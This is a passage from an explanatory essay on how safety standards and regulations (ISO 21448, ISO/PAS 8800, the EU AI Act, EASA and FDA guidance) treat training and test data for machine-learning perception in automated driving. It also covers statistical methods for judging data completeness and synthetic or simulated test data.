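ISO 26262 covers hazards in cars caused by malfunctions, such as a broken circuit in a camera, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Gaps in training data mostly fall under ISO 21448. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) says that ISO 21448 requires data sets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

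ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. Its chapter on data covers safety analysis, requirements, design, checking and maintenance of data sets. Other parts cover virtual and physical testing, collecting data from vehicles in use, and retraining. According to its introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It relies on each project to make its own safety argument and to work out details such as the right number of night images.

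Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, try to make the approach more concrete in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They propose setting a measurable target for each property of the data and linking it to a safety requirement. For the van, "enough night driving" might become "at least 500 pedestrians on unlit streets, from at least 50 separate trips". An auditor can check whether the data meets that target, but this doesn't establish that 500 pedestrians are enough.

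### Aviation, EU law and medical devices

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first concept paper as guidance for Level 1 applications, in which machine learning assists a human. A second edition in 2024 added Level 2, in which people and the system work as a team. In this non-binding guidance, the agency expects applicants to define the operating domain and check that their data are complete and representative of it.

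Article 10 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. As adopted in 2024, it requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the setting where people will use the system. The article doesn't mention cameras or scanners, although a change of sensor could make data unrepresentative. It mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to sensitive personal data when developers look for bias. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Article 10 would not apply directly to the van, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle-approval law.

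The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published ten principles of good machine-learning practice with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2021. They are more explicit about sensors. Training and test data should represent the measurements a device will receive as well as its patients. Developers should also consider whether training and test data are linked by shared patients, hospitals or acquisition methods. The agency's draft guidance from January 2025 covers what manufacturers should submit for approval.

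The documents all call for data that represents the conditions of use. None of these general requirements specifies a number of images or the best share of synthetic data. This is reasonable, since the best share in the experiments ranged from 25% for camouflaged vehicles to 99% for a robot moving a cup. But it means the developer and whoever reviews the safety case must make the hardest decision, which is how many images to use and what share should be synthetic.

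### Domains that nobody can specify in full

Abrecht and colleagues point out that any description of an open world has to be coarse, which leads to a more basic objection. If nobody can list every detail that matters, no firm can show that its data cover them all. Completeness in a safety case then means only that the data cover the listed conditions.

ISO 21448 allows for this limit. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known scenarios and, if necessary, change the system. They then have to show that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is acceptably low, and monitor vehicles in use to check that estimate. Abrecht and colleagues point out that unknown scenarios are a problem for every automated driving system, whether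 or not it uses neural networks.

The firm can estimate part of this remaining risk from how often it still finds something new. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly

$$\hat p_{new}=\frac{n_1}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of observations and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose the firm classifies 10,000 hours of driving by the most unusual condition in each hour, and 12 conditions occur only once. The chance of a new condition in the next hour is then about 0.12%. A fleet of 200 vans driving eight hours a day would meet about two new conditions daily. This doesn't tell the firm how dangerous they would be, and it works only if someone recognises them as new. It also assumes that future driving resembles the sample, so a new depot in the mountains would require a new estimate.

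The firm can state the remaining risk in its safety case, keep the vans out of conditions for which it has too little evidence, and store images for the next training set when a monitor raises an alarm or a driver brakes for someone the detector missed. Hodge and colleagues add that a safety case must stay up to date for as long as the system is in use, because evidence from operation can invalidate its assumptions.

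This reply solves only part of the problem. The best monitors in the driving tests described earlier missed about a third of the scenes with real rain. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor raises no alarm, and the van happens to pass at a safe distance, the failure may go unnoticed. Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by counting inputs that pass the monitor but cause failures. To count them, the firm needs an independent way to find out what was there, such as a second sensor or people who review random recordings.

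### Why synthetic test data need their own justification

Errors in synthetic test data are harder to discover than errors in synthetic training data, which can show up as poor performance on real tests. If simulated pedestrians stand out too clearly from the fog, the detector gets a good score, and the firm has no reason to look further. Evidence that synthetic images helped in training therefore doesn't show that they give an accurate measure of performance.

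Synthetic tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a detector misses a simulated child running in front of the van, engineers can investigate whether the cause also exists in reality. Finding the simulated child is only weak evidence that the detector would find a real one. Sahu and Carlan therefore judge new test data by whether the data lower a model's score, and report lower scores for a stop-sign detector and a system that outlines railway tracks. A test built this way can't estimate the average error rate in use, because it deliberately overrepresents difficult cases.

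van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose using synthetic data for estimates as well. Their method, 3S Testing, mainly addresses tables of data, such as patient records. It first trains a generator on the real test set. The user then chooses which variables *c* change, such as age, and the generator fills in the remaining variables *r*:

$$p_{shift}(x_c,x_r)=p(x_r\mid x_c)\;p_{new}(x_c).$$

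For example, a hospital that expects older patients can enter their likely ages, generate matching records and measure a model's accuracy on them.

In one experiment, researchers trained several models on American cancer records and used the method to estimate the models' accuracy on British patients. They gave the method the British distribution of some patient characteristics. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary American test set and 18.0 for a test set resampled to resemble the British patients. The method also ranked the models correctly.

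The generator adds no new facts about patients, but it can improve an estimate for a small group by using patterns from the whole data set, so the result depends less on a few records. The estimate may be biased if the small group doesn't follow those patterns. Van Breugel and colleagues assume that the relation $p(x_r\mid x_c)$ stays the same, exclude concept shift and warn that the method may fail with only a handful of samples. A few older patients may be enough to start from, but a generator trained on the van's daytime images has no night images to learn from.

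### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

Suppose the firm trains and tests its detector in the same simulator, which draws fog as an even grey layer, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The detector learns to detect objects through the grey layer and passes the test, because the training and test images contain the same mistake. If the firm also uses the test score to choose among several detectors, it may choose one that relies on flaws in the simulator.

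SMIRK avoids part of this problem because it is both tested and used in a simulator. Its safety case wouldn't carry over to a real road without new evidence. Its developers also found that simulation particularly limits the value of negative examples, the images without pedestrians. This is plausible, since a simulator contains only the objects that someone put into it and so lacks many of the things on a real street that might look like a person.

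A second simulator for testing would reveal only the mistakes that the two don't share, so real recordings are a better check. The firm could take *n* real scenes, build a simulated twin of each, and combine them with a much larger number *N* of simulated scenes:

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell^{sim}_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell^{real}_i-\ell^{sim}_i\big).$$

The first term is the average simulated loss, and the second corrects it by the average difference between real scenes and their twins. If both sets sample the same conditions in the same proportions, the simulator's bias cancels out. The correlation ρ between real and simulated losses determines whether the estimate is also more precise than one from the real scenes alone. If the real and simulated losses have equal variance and *N* is very large, the estimate's variance is 2(1−ρ) times that of the real-only estimate. With ρ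 = 0.9, 200 real scenes give the same precision as 1,000 without a simulator. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 143, so the firm would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

The twins therefore show whether the simulator is good enough for this test. Pais and colleagues made a similar check by comparing people in real dark photographs with people in photographs they had darkened. The method still requires real recordings from the condition being tested, and the firm has to keep them out of training.
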